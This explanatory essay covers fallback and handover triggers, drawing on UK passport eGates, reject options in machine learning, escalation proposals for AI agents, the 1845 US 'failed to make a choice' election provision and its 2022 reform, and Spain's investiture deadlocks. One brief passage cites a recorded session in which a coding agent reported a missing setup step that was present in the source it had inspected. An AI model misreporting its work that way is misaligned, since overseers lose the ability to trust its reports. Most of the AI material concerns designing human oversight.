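# When an AI system should hand over: how fallback triggers are written, and whether to list them or leave them open

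## What a fallback rule has to settle

A fallback rule is the part of a decision procedure that determines what happens when the procedure cannot reach a decision, or when nobody should trust the decision it would reach. Constitutions contain fallback rules for elections without a winner, engineers write them for reactors and autopilots, and software developers now write them for AI systems that may have to stop and ask a person.

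The automatic passport gates at British airports are an everyday example of a fallback. A traveller places a passport on a reader and looks into a camera, and software compares the live face with the photograph stored in the passport's chip. The gate opens for most people, but it sometimes stays shut because the chip is damaged or the traveller has kept a hat on. The traveller then goes to a nearby desk, where an officer does the check by hand and makes the decision that the gate could not. In a *Border Force letter about eGates*, Steve Dann, the chief operating officer of Border Force, which runs the controls, describes the gates and the manual check as two methods of conducting the same process.

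### The parts of the rule

The gate's comparison is the *primary procedure*, the normal way of making the decision. In other settings, it might be a vote or an official's ruling. The officer's check is the *fallback*, and the *trigger* is the condition for switching from the primary procedure to the fallback. Border Force's guidance page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists the common triggers: a fault in the gate, an unreadable chip, a face that does not match, a missing digital permission to travel, and a child whose relationship to the accompanying adult needs checking.

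A fallback rule has to settle who or what detects that the condition holds, and who or what has the authority to declare it met. At an ePassport gate the same software does both, while officers around the gate share the work among themselves. David Neal, then the independent inspector of British border controls, describes their roles in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2024). His staff visited Heathrow, Luton and Stansted in May 2023. A roving officer watches the queue and may pull out anyone who seems to merit a closer look. A monitoring officer follows the gates on screens and has some power to intervene. A referrals officer questions the people whom the gates have turned away.

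A fallback that passes control from a machine to a person or another system is a *handover*, and whoever or whatever takes over is the *receiver*. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that a recommendation system that declines to act may fall back to a default ranking, and a Microsoft design guide suggests falling back to an older technology or a simpler version of the same model. A human receiver needs to know what is going on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, recommends that a handover convey the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left. It also recommends an explicit record of who holds control, since otherwise each party may expect the other to act. Something similar happened at Heathrow when Neal's inspectors asked a roving officer whether the job included spotting unaccompanied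 children. The officer replied that the monitoring officer would do that.

A fallback rule has to limit how long the primary procedure runs and leave the receiver enough time to act. Without a limit, the procedure may keep trying indefinitely. The 2015 technical guidelines from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, therefore require a gate to stop after a time-out if it cannot capture or verify a face. A person is too slow to step in when a robot is about to fall or collide, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves such hazards to automatic protection. Even at an airport, the delay can be awkward. A referrals officer at Heathrow, who had neither a radio nor a desk telephone, met a passenger with an alert against their name. A colleague used his own mobile to reach the control room, and a senior officer arrived eight minutes later.

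The *last resort* is what happens when the receiver does not or cannot take over. Neal reports that referrals desks at Heathrow stood empty for a significant period, but states elsewhere in the same report that a referrals officer was always in post. A traveller facing an empty desk waits, because every passenger must establish eligibility before entering. Waiting is tolerable in an arrivals hall but useless in an aircraft. Software can use a different default. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps) can ask a person a question and include the answer it will assume if the person doesn't reply within a set time.

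Finally, a fallback rule has to settle how normal work resumes. At Stansted the gates failed repeatedly for a few minutes at a time, and the duty officer and airport staff managed the queue until the gates were working again. Longer tasks need more preparation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent save its full working state before it escalates, so that it can continue from the same point once a person has given guidance. Deciding when to give control back can be as hard as deciding when to take it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) starts from a recorded session in which a coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place and later reported that a setup step was missing, although it was in the source the agent had inspected. The paper addresses both whether a supervisor should step in and when the agent should regain its autonomy.

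### Four ways a decision stays incomplete

Sometimes the procedure produces no result, for example when the chip does not open or the time runs out before the camera has a usable picture. A clock or an error code is enough to detect this.

In other cases the system produces a result that is too uncertain to act on, as when a face resembles the photograph but not closely enough. Machine learning researchers have studied this since at least 1970 as the *reject option*, which lets a model withhold a prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls withholding for this reason *ambiguity rejection* and explains why more training data may not remove the need for it. The available measurements may not separate the classes, so cases that look identical can have different answers. Or the type of model may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted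 to a curved boundary.

A third possibility is that the situation lies outside what the system was designed for. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term *novelty rejection* for cases where the input is too unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken, conditions have changed, or somebody has built an input to deceive the model. A separate filter can detect novelty by comparing the incoming case with the training data before the model processes it. Detecting ambiguity, by contrast, normally requires the model's own output, usually a confidence score, and is only as reliable as that score. Because a model may return a high score even for a case it wasn't designed to handle, a confidence threshold alone is weak protection against unfamiliar cases.

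Finally, the system may lack permission to decide, however sure it is. A traveller whose nationality is not on the approved list goes to an officer even if the face matches perfectly. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, largely concerns this kind of handover. Under the proposal, an agent escalates when a rule prohibits the action outright, when the action can't be undone, or when it is unclear whether the action is allowed. The agent escalates an irreversible action even if the action appears to comply with every rule.

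One case can belong to more than one kind. Children under 120 centimetres are not allowed to use the British gates because the scanners might not detect them.

### False and missed triggers

A trigger can fail in two ways. A *false trigger* starts the fallback when the primary procedure would have done well. A *missed trigger* does not start the fallback when the case needs it. Border agencies measure both errors under other names. A text from the US National Academies defines the false rejection rate as the share of travellers the system rejects although they had the right to pass. The false acceptance rate concerns those who pass but should not have.

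When the trigger is a score threshold, moving it makes one error less common and the other more common. The figures below are invented, for a gate that checks 10,000 travellers, ten of whom carry somebody else's passport, and refers everyone whose match score is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Genuine travellers referred (false triggers) | Impostors let through (missed triggers) | Total sent to officers |
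|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 4 | 56 |
| 60 | 200 | 2 | 208 |
| 70 | 500 | 1 | 509 |
| 80 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,510 |

As the threshold rises, each additional impostor caught comes with more false triggers. Raising it from 50 to 60 adds 75 false triggers per additional impostor caught, while raising it from 70 to 80 adds 1,000. Which row to choose depends on how serious each kind of error is, and the section on breast screening works through such a calculation. Frontex sets two limits for face recognition: a false acceptance rate of at most 0.1 per cent and, at that setting, a false rejection rate that should not exceed 5 per cent.

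Missed triggers are the harder of the two to count, because an impostor who gets through goes undetected. Frontex recommends comparing each traveller's live face with the passport photographs of the previous ten people, as well as with the traveller's own, to produce pairs that should fail. It asks for at least 30,000 such comparisons, enough to produce about 30 false acceptances if the system's false acceptance rate is exactly at the limit.

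The last column of the table matters too, because officers are a limited resource. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on controlling AI systems with the methods of operations research, treats the threshold as a balance among missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. At Luton and Stansted, much of that workload came from bad records. EU citizens whose applications for settled status had failed at first but later succeeded were still being sent to the desk because the old entry remained on Home Office systems. They needed that entry deleted, since changing the match threshold would not have helped. Neal's inspectors never saw a referrals officer use the equipment for detecting impostors. They suspected that the large number of record-based referrals was the reason, which would mean that false triggers had changed how officers checked everyone sent to the desk.

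### Listed and open-ended triggers

The gates use a *listed trigger*, which covers only specific, checkable conditions fixed in advance. The roving officer uses an *open-ended trigger*, a general standard that someone must interpret when the case arises, such as "merits further examination", "emergency" or "unsure".

Lawyers have long debated the same choice, and the usual starting point is Louis Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a numerical speed limit, before people act. A court determines the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when it later judges what somebody did. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding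 how to act and for the court.

Rules are therefore worth drafting when similar cases recur. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule takes 100 hours to draft and six minutes to apply, while a standard takes 10 hours to draft and an hour to apply. The rule takes 90 more hours to draft but saves 54 minutes on each case, so the total time is equal after 100 cases, and the rule saves time from then on. A passport gate handles that many cases almost at once, but a rule for constitutional deadlocks may never be used that often.

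For fallbacks, the argument gives reasons to prefer a standard and reasons to prefer a list. The events that most need a fallback are often rare and unlike one another, which favours a standard. But a court has time to interpret a standard, while the person interpreting a trigger may have only seconds. The delay is itself a drawback of applying a standard, which favours a list.

People who prefer lists say they are predictable and hard to abuse. With a list, they argue, everyone can know beforehand what will start the fallback, an auditor can check afterwards whether it should have started, and nobody can declare or ignore an emergency for convenience. Evidence from the airports gives some support to the worry about leaving the decision to discretion. Border Force recommends two or more roving officers where there are more than ten gates, but the Home Office declined to make this a firm requirement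 and left it to "tactical assessments by managers on the ground". Inspectors found one officer on duty at each airport, even with thirty gates open at Stansted, where managers cited a shortage of suitably trained staff.

Standards are useful because they cover cases nobody foresaw. One roving officer looked through the passport of a traveller who was fully eligible for the gates, noticed that pages were missing and called in a forgery specialist, although missing pages are not among the published reasons for a referral. But the result depends heavily on who holds the discretion. Another roving officer, who had limited safeguarding training, did not engage with a single passenger in twenty minutes of observation. Predictable triggers also help people who want to evade them, and Border Force says that it may not always explain a refusal, for reasons of national security.

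Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the question of how finely a law distinguishes cases from the question of when it gets its content. The common complaint that lists are crude rests on confusing the two. A list can be as detailed as its drafters' resources allow, so crudeness is a reason to write a better list. However, more detail doesn't help with a case that no drafter imagined.

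### The reversed list

Designers can use a list and still send unforeseen cases to a person if they list what the machine may decide alone and hand over everything else. Britain's passport e-gates work this way. Neil Lancefield reported in *Passport e-gates now available to children aged eight and nine* that the gates are open to citizens of Britain, the European Union and about a dozen other named countries, and to members of a registered traveller scheme. Children must be at least eight years old and 120 centimetres tall, and accompanied by an adult. Everyone else sees an officer, including people whose circumstances the Home Office did not foresee.

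Under an ordinary list of triggers, an unforeseen case stays with the machine and may become a missed trigger. If the list instead names the cases the machine may handle, an unforeseen case goes to the receiver, and the worst likely outcome is a false trigger and some lost time. Widening the machine's remit then takes a deliberate decision, as with the minimum age for using eGates. In 2023 it was twelve, and Border Force had just run a trial with younger children at some ports. The limit later fell to ten and then, on 8 July 2026, to eight. In *8 and 9-year-olds now eligible to use eGates* (2026), the Home Office expected the last change to admit 1.5 million more children over the following year. The remit can also be narrowed. *Assured autonomy* proposes that an AI system lose permitted actions when a warning signal crosses a hard threshold, revert to a conservative policy if the breaches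 persist, and need human authorization if the danger continues.

Listing the cases a system may handle, and handing over the rest, takes up more of the receiver's time. Until July 2026 a family with a nine-year-old had to queue for an officer, however simple their case, and if the list is too narrow, officers will see many people the gates could have handled. The list also won't catch everything unforeseen, because something unexpected can turn up inside a category it allows, as it did with the traveller whose pages were missing.

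## United States presidential elections: replacing "failed to make a choice"

Unlike the software in a passport gate, the people who judge whether an election has failed may belong to the losing side and gain from triggering the fallback. Between 1845 and 2022, United States law had an open-ended trigger for failed presidential elections, and in 2020 the losing candidate tried to use it.

Americans choose their president through electors. Each state appoints as many electors as it has senators and representatives, and the District of Columbia appoints three, for a total of 538. Sunstein (2023), in *The Rule of Law v. "Party Nature"*, points out that there are three election days. Voters go to the polls in November, the electors vote about six weeks later, and Congress meets about three weeks after that to count their votes. The two later steps are usually formalities, but they matter a great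 deal when a state's November result is missing or in dispute.

### The 1845 provision

At first, states could appoint their electors at any time within a 34-day window. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Republican National Committee* (2026), this led to widespread fraud, or at least allegations of it, because voters could travel to several states and vote in each. In 1845, Congress therefore set a single national day, the Tuesday after the first Monday in November.

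Congress also added an exception in case a state could not finish on that day. If a state had held an election but had "failed to make a choice on the day prescribed by law", it could appoint its electors later, "in such a manner as the legislature of such State may direct".

The exception was mainly for two practical problems, according to the *Comparison of Proposals to Update the Electoral Count Act of 1887*, a February 2022 chart from three advocacy groups. One was run-offs, which a state had to hold on a later day if it required a majority to win and three candidates split the vote. The other was physical difficulty in completing the election, for instance because of bad weather. In either case, anyone could see that the state had no result.

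The wording covered much more than that. Congress did not define failure, name anyone to declare it or require any evidence of it. It also set no deadline for the later appointment and did not require the legislature to hold another popular vote. As written, the law allowed a legislature that considered the election a failure to pick the electors itself.

A separate law with different wording covered elections to Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2004), which advises Congress, noted that federal courts had generally allowed states to reschedule congressional elections in "exigent" circumstances. It warned that presidential elections might raise different issues because of the "failure to make a choice" provision.

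### Claims of failure in 2000 and 2020

*The Electoral Count Act* (Muller, 2022), a law professor's testimony to a Senate committee, reports that no state ever used the provision for an emergency in a presidential election. People did invoke it, however, in arguments about close or disputed results. During Florida's recount in 2000, some suggested that the state's inability to settle the result in time might itself be a failure to make a choice, and that the legislature needed to appoint the presumed winner's electors. In 2020, some went further and suggested that a legislature could decide for itself that the state's popular election had failed, and then appoint the electors.

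Donald Trump made a version of this argument in court after losing Wisconsin to Joe Biden. According to Sunstein, Trump asked a federal judge to find the election so corrupt that it required intervention, and to send the matter to the Republican-controlled state legislature, which would then have chosen how to appoint the electors. *The Electoral Count Act* (Eisen, 2022), testimony from the same Senate hearing as Muller's, cites a petition to the Supreme Court over Pennsylvania's election that also relied on the 1845 provision. The Court declined to hear it. Eisen counts more than 60 lawsuits that Trump and his allies filed or encouraged, none of which established fraud. No legislature replaced its state's electors.

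By 2020, people were using "failed" very differently from its original use, which was for a state that had no winner because it needed a run-off. Florida in 2000 had no settled winner as its deadlines approached. Wisconsin in 2020 had a winner, but the loser was asking a court not to trust the result.

A vague trigger helps anyone who would do better under the fallback than under the primary procedure. They only have to describe what happened in the trigger's words, without showing that the procedure broke down in the way its designers feared. The 1845 provision made this easier because, on the 2020 reading, the legislature would both judge whether the election had failed and decide what happened next, so it would have increased its own power by finding a failure.

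Eisen and Sunstein disagree about how much the wording contributed to the crisis. Eisen believes that flaws in the election statutes contributed to the breakdown of 6 January 2021, when a mob attacked the Capitol as Congress was counting the electors' votes. Sunstein holds that nothing in the Electoral Count Act, the 1887 law that governed the count, could be blamed for that day, although he thinks its ambiguities could have become a serious problem later. The refusals by courts and legislatures in 2020 give Sunstein's view some support. But the outcome depended on what particular judges and legislators were willing to do, since the 1845 wording gave them little to rely on.

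More precise wording alone would not have been enough. Eisen mentions a North Carolina law, still in force when he testified, that let the legislature replace the state's electors if the governor had not certified them by a federal deadline. Nobody could dispute whether the deadline had passed, but anyone able to delay certification could set off the trigger, so a listed trigger like this can also be abused.

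### When nobody has a majority

The Constitution has its own fallback for the national result. Under the Twelfth Amendment, a candidate wins with votes from a majority of the "whole number of electors appointed". If nobody gets that majority, the House of Representatives chooses the president from the leading candidates. Each state's delegation has one vote, whatever the state's population, so a candidate who is behind among the electors may still be ahead in the House.

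Even a majority trigger leaves room for argument, because the majority is of the electors "appointed". If Congress refuses to count some electors' votes, it must decide whether those electors still belong in the total. Muller calls this the "denominator" problem and says it is 200 years old.

Suppose candidate A wins 275 electors and candidate B wins 263, and somebody challenges the electors of one or two states that voted for A.

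| What happens | Votes for A | Votes for B | Electors counted as appointed | Majority needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress counts every vote | 275 | 263 | 538 | 270 | A wins |
| A legislature replaces ten of A's electors with supporters of B | 265 | 273 | 538 | 270 | B wins |
| Congress rejects ten votes for A but keeps those electors in the total | 265 | 263 | 538 | 270 | The House chooses |
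| Congress treats ten of A's electors as never appointed | 265 | 263 | 528 | 265 | A wins |
| Congress treats twenty of A's electors as never appointed | 255 | 263 | 518 | 260 | B wins |

If Congress rejects ten of A's votes but keeps those electors in the total, A has 265 votes, short of the 270 needed, and loses an outright victory even though B has gained nothing. If Congress also removes the ten electors from the total, the total falls to 528 and A's 265 votes are just enough for a majority. Removing twenty of A's electors makes B the winner without a House vote.

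With only two candidates, subtracting excluded electors from the total always produces a winner unless the remaining votes are tied. This makes the House fallback rarer, which Muller counts as an advantage. The drawback is that excluding enough of one candidate's electors makes the other candidate president without a House vote.

Muller explains that under the reform bill before the Senate in 2022, the total number of electors would exclude any whom a state failed to appoint or did not validly appoint under its own law. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Presidential Election Reform Act* (2022), addressed each possible objection separately. For example, it would remove constitutionally ineligible electors from the total but keep electors whose votes Congress rejected because they were cast on the wrong day or for an ineligible candidate.

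Congress also made it harder to exclude a state's electoral votes. Under the old rules, one senator and one representative could force a debate by objecting to them. The 2022 reform raised the requirement to one-fifth of each chamber, and both chambers must then uphold the objection by a majority.

### What the 2022 law changed

The Electoral Count Reform Act, which became law in December 2022, abolished the "failed to make a choice" provision. States must now appoint their electors on election day, under state laws enacted before that day. The one exception is in the definition of "election day" in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023).

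Only states that appoint their electors by popular vote can use the exception. The state must have needed to modify the period of voting because of "force majeure events that are extraordinary and catastrophic", and it must do so under a law it enacted before election day. Force majeure is a legal term for an overwhelming event outside anyone's control, such as an earthquake or a war. If the state meets these conditions, "election day" includes the modified period, and votes cast during it are on time.

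The exception no longer covers run-offs, although they were one of the two reasons for having it. The libertarian Cato Institute had recommended keeping run-offs in the exception, according to the *Comparison of Proposals to Update the Electoral Count Act of 1887*.

Congress could have removed the fallback, so that voting had to take place on election day whatever happened. Muller rejects that option because an emergency can coincide with an election, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did with a primary in New York.

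The state law has to be in place beforehand because legislators who write an emergency rule in a quiet year can't be sure which party it will help. Once the votes are in, everybody knows who would benefit from more voting, and the temptation to adjust the rule is strong. Sunstein quotes a senator who had watched the disputed election of 1876 and blamed "party nature" for able men putting a party victory before the country. Sunstein thinks the great merit of the 2022 law is that it limits such manoeuvring after the vote, by Congress as well as by the states. Congress kept a standard rather than a rule at the federal level, but required each state to settle the procedure in advance.

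The remedy also became much narrower. A failed election could let the legislature choose the electors instead of the voters under the 1845 provision, but the 2022 law only lets a state change or extend the voting period. Muller emphasizes that a state cannot cancel the election or hold a new one. The original election continues, and absentee ballots, including those from soldiers overseas, still count.

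This change probably does more to prevent abuse than the new description of the event does. Under the old rule, a false trigger could have overridden a state's voters, which gave the losing side a strong reason to look for one. A false trigger now leads to some extra voting, which could still matter in a very close state but doesn't let the people who declare the emergency choose the winner.

### The stricter drafts

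A draft that senators released in February 2022 and the bill that the House passed that September would both have controlled the trigger much more tightly, by naming the events that counted and giving the decision to federal judges.

| | Senate draft | House bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that count | Major disaster, terrorism, war, insurrection, power outage, arson or malicious destruction of property, cyber attack | Major natural disaster, terrorism, widespread power outage | Force majeure events that are "extraordinary and catastrophic" |
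| Who decides | A federal court, if a candidate sues | Three federal judges, if a candidate sues | The state, under its existing law |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence | None stated |
| Must the lost votes be able to affect the result? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest extension | 14 days | 5 days | None stated |
| Area | The whole state | The affected area | Left to state law |

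"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard for a criminal conviction. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a lower standard, but still higher than the usual one in civil cases, which is that a claim is more likely true than not. A higher standard makes false triggers rarer but missed triggers more common. Under the Senate draft, a court would have had to refuse more time if it had a reasonable doubt that a disaster had stopped enough people from voting, even if it thought this was very likely.

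An outcome-determinative test requires that the lost votes could change the winner. Suppose a flood keeps 30,000 people from voting. A candidate who is 200,000 votes behind in the state cannot catch up even if all of them support her, so the court refuses an extension. A candidate who is 20,000 behind could win with more than 25,000 of the 30,000 votes, so the court may allow an extension if the other conditions hold.

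The test stops a candidate with no chance of winning from prolonging the election. But the 30,000 people lose their votes whenever the race is not close, and the late voters in a close race know how much their votes matter. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because the House bill required a candidate to sue no later than the day after the election, when officials might still have been counting and nobody could be sure of the margin.

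The House bill dealt with several other parts of a fallback rule that the enacted definition leaves open. The extension had to be as short as the event allowed. Ballots already cast remained valid, and those voters did not have to do anything further. As a last resort, if the disaster made extra voting impossible, the court would declare this and officials would count the valid ballots they had, as far as practicable.

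Both drafts tried to deter people from setting off the trigger on purpose. Under the House bill, if a candidate sued without a good-faith basis, the candidate's lawyers would have been liable for three times the other parties' legal costs. The Senate draft included criminal penalties for anyone who caused a catastrophe to force an extended election.

Under either draft, only a candidate, who has a stake in the result, could start the process. But a judge would decide whether the trigger had been met, so the person who gains would not be the one who declares it met. The enacted law has no such separation, since a state's officials may belong to the same party as a candidate who needs more votes.

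Muller still preferred the enacted approach. He thought it unwise to rely on a new kind of federal lawsuit that courts would first try out during a crisis. States already have emergency procedures that their officials know. In Utah, for example, the lieutenant governor can designate a different method, time or location for voting. State procedures also apply to state offices on the same ballot. If a federal court controlled only the presidential part, a state might have to keep the polls open for governor while closing them for president.

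### The objection that the new words are still vague

Eisen welcomed the end of the 1845 provision but feared that Congress was about to repeat its mistake, because the Senate bill he was discussing referred to "extraordinary and catastrophic events" without defining them. He read the bill as leaving the definition to the states, and gave examples of what might follow. After the same hurricane, one state might extend voting by twenty days while its neighbour allowed five days or none. A legislature might define voter fraud, or even the suspicion of it, as a catastrophe. Officials might extend voting only in the precincts where their party expected to gain.

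He was partly concerned about who would soon hold office. He cited a late July 2022 count of 26 candidates for governor and 20 for secretary of state who denied the result of the 2020 election. He proposed that Congress write the definitions into the federal statute.

Bob Bauer and Jack Goldsmith, two lawyers whose article Eisen cites, had argued that the phrase was too narrow to cover claims of fraud. Muller agreed on the substance. He testified that a state could not call "any amount of rainfall" an emergency, because federal law also required the event to be extraordinary and catastrophic.

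The disagreement was about grammar. In the Senate bill, the words "as provided under laws of the State" directly followed "extraordinary and catastrophic events" without a comma, so Eisen could read them as meaning events that state law defines as catastrophic. Muller read them as meaning that state law supplied the procedure for modifying the vote, while the event still had to meet a federal standard.

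Before passing the sentence, Congress added commas around the description of the event. These arguably tie "as provided under laws of the State" to the modification of voting, and so favour Muller's reading. Congress also added "force majeure", a phrase Eisen had used for the kind of event he wanted the law to cover. Suspicion of fraud is hard to describe as force majeure, and it seems unlikely to make more voting necessary, because it doesn't prevent anyone from voting.

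These changes address the fraud example better than the other examples. Neighbouring states may still respond differently to the same hurricane, which Muller considers unremarkable because states already differ in their ballots and deadlines. The definition does not limit how long an extension can last, but a state must certify its electors six days before they meet, so voting and counting have to fit into about five weeks. The definition also drops the House bill's requirement that the extension match the area of the disaster, so the risk that officials will choose precincts that suit them depends on each state's law and on the courts.

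One reply to the demand for a definition is that no list can name every disaster. Muller comes close to saying this when he praises the bill for not trying to define the entire scope of emergencies. He is more direct when he discusses another part of the law, the grounds on which members of Congress may object to electoral votes, and doubts that a detailed list would be comprehensive enough. In *Watson*, the Supreme Court quotes an older version of the argument from *The Federalist*, the essays written in the 1780s in support of the Constitution. The quoted essay's author doubted that anyone could write an election law "applicable to every probable change in the situation of the country", and concluded that somebody had to have discretion.

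The rival drafts support this reply. They were written in the same year to address the same problem, but only the Senate draft included cyber attacks. An attack that wiped the electronic voter rolls without endangering anyone's life would have counted under the Senate draft but probably not under the House bill, which defined terrorism as involving acts dangerous to human life. An accidental release of poison gas that emptied a city would also have fallen outside the House list, because it is not a natural disaster, terrorism or a power outage.

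The reply is weaker as a defence of leaving the words undefined. The House Administration Committee's staff had suggested an intermediate form, "natural disasters, terrorist attacks, and similar force majeure events". Such examples show a judge what kind of event Congress had in mind, and "similar" leaves room for one that nobody foresaw. Congress adopted the general term without the examples.

### The provision since 2022

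The exception applies only to presidential elections, so states have had one opportunity to use it, in 2024, and apparently none did. It has been cited most prominently as evidence in a case about mail ballots that arrive late.

Mississippi counts absentee ballots that voters post by election day and that reach officials within five business days afterwards. The Republican National Committee and others sued, arguing that federal law required officials to have the ballots by election day. In June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the argument 5–4. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, relied in part on the wording of the 2022 exception, which allows election day to include a modified "period of voting". This suggested to her that federal law requires only voting to happen by election day and leaves the deadline for receiving ballots to the states.

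Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that when Congress passed the election-day laws, a vote was not complete until an official had received the ballot. In his view, a state that accepts ballots after election day is therefore extending the voting period, even if every voter posted their ballot on time.

After the ruling, states need the emergency exception less often. If a storm delays the post but people have already voted, a state whose law allows late arrivals can count their ballots without declaring a catastrophe. About 30 states count at least some absentee ballots that arrive late. A state still needs the exception when a disaster stops people from voting at all, and the Court had no reason to decide which disasters would qualify.

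## Deadlock rules in Spain's parliament and the papal conclave

Americans could argue over whether an election had "failed" because the 1845 law did not define failure. Spain's constitution avoids that argument by setting a deadline. If parliament has not agreed on a prime minister within two months of its first vote on a candidate, the king dissolves it and voters elect a new parliament. But the two months don't start until that first vote, and in early 2016 seven weeks passed without one.

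### How Spain chooses a prime minister

Spaniards elect the 350 members of the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, which then chooses the prime minister. Under Article 99 of the 1978 constitution, the king consults the parties and proposes a candidate through the speaker of Congress. The candidate presents a programme and needs an absolute majority, or 176 votes, to win the *investiture vote*. A candidate who falls short gets a second vote two days later, which requires only more votes in favour than against. If that fails too, the king can make further proposals.

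Article 99.5 is the fallback. If no candidate has won within two months "from the first investiture vote", the king dissolves both chambers and calls new elections, and the speaker countersigns (text reproduced in Villanueva Turnes, 2017, *El nombramiento ordinario del presidente del Gobierno de España*). Nobody has to judge whether the talks are hopeless, which suits a king who must stay out of party politics. The fallback goes further than it needs to, because it also dissolves the Senate, which has no say in choosing the prime minister. Revenga Sánchez (2017), in *La funcionalidad del artículo 99 de la Constitución*, expects wide agreement that this makes no sense.

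Article 99.5 was not needed for almost forty years. In the ten elections from 1979 to 2011, the two largest parties together won between 65 and 84 per cent of the vote, and Congress confirmed a prime minister within 27 to 60 days. The 2016 dissolution was the first under the article, according to *La investidura del Presidente del Gobierno* (López Rubio, 2017).

### The deadlock of 2016

The election of 20 December 2015 split Congress four ways. Mariano Rajoy's conservative People's Party won 123 seats, the Socialists 90, the left-wing Podemos and its allies 69, and the centrist Ciudadanos 40. Rajoy, who stayed on as acting prime minister, wanted a grand coalition with the Socialists, but they refused. When the king offered to nominate him on 22 January 2016, he declined because he saw no prospect of winning the vote in Congress.

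He was entitled to do so. As Revenga Sánchez explains, a person becomes a candidate only when the king makes a formal proposal and the speaker countersigns it, and nobody can be forced to accept. But Congress could not vote without a candidate, and the two months could not begin until it voted. Rajoy's deputy, Soraya Sáenz de Santamaría, spoke publicly of a "constitutional vacuum". On a literal reading, the acting government could have stayed in office indefinitely.

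The Socialist leader, Pedro Sánchez, then agreed to stand. Even with the support of Ciudadanos he was far short of a majority, but his defeat on 2 March started the two-month period for electing a prime minister.

| Date in 2016 | Event | Two-month clock |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | The new Congress meets | Not running |
| 22 January | Rajoy declines to stand | Not running |
| 2 March | Sánchez loses his first vote, 130 to 219 | Starts |
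| 4 March | Sánchez loses his second vote, 131 to 219 | Running |
| 3 May | The king dissolves parliament | Ran out the day before |
| 26 June | Spain votes again | Not running |
| 31 August | Rajoy loses a first vote, 170 to 180 | Starts again |
| 2 September | Rajoy loses a second vote, 170 to 180 | Running |
| 27 October | Rajoy stands again and loses, 170 to 180 | Four days left |
| 29 October | Rajoy wins, 170 to 111, with 68 abstentions | Two days left |

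*La elección parlamentaria del presidente del Gobierno en España* (Mateos y de Cabo, 2017) argues that Article 99.5 presumes that at least one candidate will always stand. In a divided parliament, however, the first candidate will probably lose in public, which starts a deadline for all the parties. An acting prime minister has the least reason to stand, since he remains in office while no deadline is running.

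The gap arose because the trigger was tied to the wrong event, a first investiture vote, which the politicians could avoid. The wording was clear, and everybody agreed on what such a vote was and that Congress had not held one.

### Ways to close the gap

One remedy is to treat the lack of a candidate as a failed vote. Spain's Council of State, which advises the government on law, took this view in a 2003 opinion on the region of Madrid. Madrid's two-month rule also counts from the first investiture vote, as Marazuela Bermejo records in a commentary on the rule. The Council considered the absence of candidates "equivalent to a failed vote", so the two months would run from when it became clear that nobody could be proposed. The regional assembly reached its deadline on 28 August 2003 without electing a president, and BOE's *Decreto 43/2003, de 29 de agosto* (2003), a decree in the official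 gazette, called a new election for 26 October.

Mateos y de Cabo doubts that this would work for the national parliament. Madrid's assembly gives candidates fifteen days to come forward, so there is a date on which their absence becomes official. The national rules contain no such period, so somebody would have to judge when there was no longer any hope of a candidate. An exact two-month clock would then start from an open-ended trigger.

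Catalonia does have an initial deadline, of ten days, and its parliament has started the countdown to a new election without a candidate first having to lose an investiture vote. No candidate had enough support after the regional election of May 2024. On 26 June the speaker, Josep Rull, read out a resolution recording this, in what Catalans call an "equivalent act" to an investiture debate. According to *Catalonia begins countdown to potential new election* (Escudé Macià, 2024), this gave the parties until 26 August to agree, with an automatic election on 13 October if they did not. ElNacional.cat reported that the parliament had also used an equivalent act when a conviction for disobedience disqualified President Quim Torra from office.

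Asturias and Aragon count their two months from the day the regional parliament first meets, which happens after every election. This leaves less time to negotiate. Under that rule, Spain's 2016 deadline would have been 13 March instead of 2 May, leaving nine days after Sánchez's second defeat to find somebody else. A longer period would solve this but would also prolong a deadlock that everyone could already see was permanent.

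Mateos y de Cabo proposes rewriting Article 99.5 to set two deadlines. The king would dissolve parliament if no candidate had stood within two months of its first meeting, or if no candidate had won within two months of the first vote. A candidate who stood late would still have time to negotiate. The change may leave a smaller gap, since neither deadline clearly covers a candidate who accepts the nomination and withdraws before the vote.

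Revenga Sánchez is more reluctant to add deadlines. He thinks the king and the speaker should be able to delay a nomination while the parties negotiate, because the real damage comes from sending voters back to the polls so soon. He also thinks Article 99 is broadly well designed and blames the parties for the deadlock. But Giménez Gluck (2017) says in *El bloqueo, evitable, de la formación del Gobierno* that the article needs to be reformed.

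But Revenga Sánchez wants to close the gap. He supports a suggestion by another constitutional lawyer, Antonio Torres del Moral, that the acting prime minister should have to stand if nobody else will. An ordinary law could impose this duty without a constitutional amendment, and it would fall on the person who gains most from delay. Revenga Sánchez would use it only when most parties clearly wanted an election, and would set no deadline. That keeps the flexibility he values, but again leaves open who decides when the duty applies.

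A more radical option is a fallback that always produces a winner. In Castilla-La Mancha, if two months of votes fail, the candidate of the party with the most seats automatically becomes regional president. In Asturias and the Basque Country, members can vote for a candidate or abstain, but cannot vote against anyone, so the candidate with the most votes eventually wins. Mateos y de Cabo accepts automatic appointment only as an extreme measure, because a head of government whom parliament has not endorsed will struggle to pass laws.

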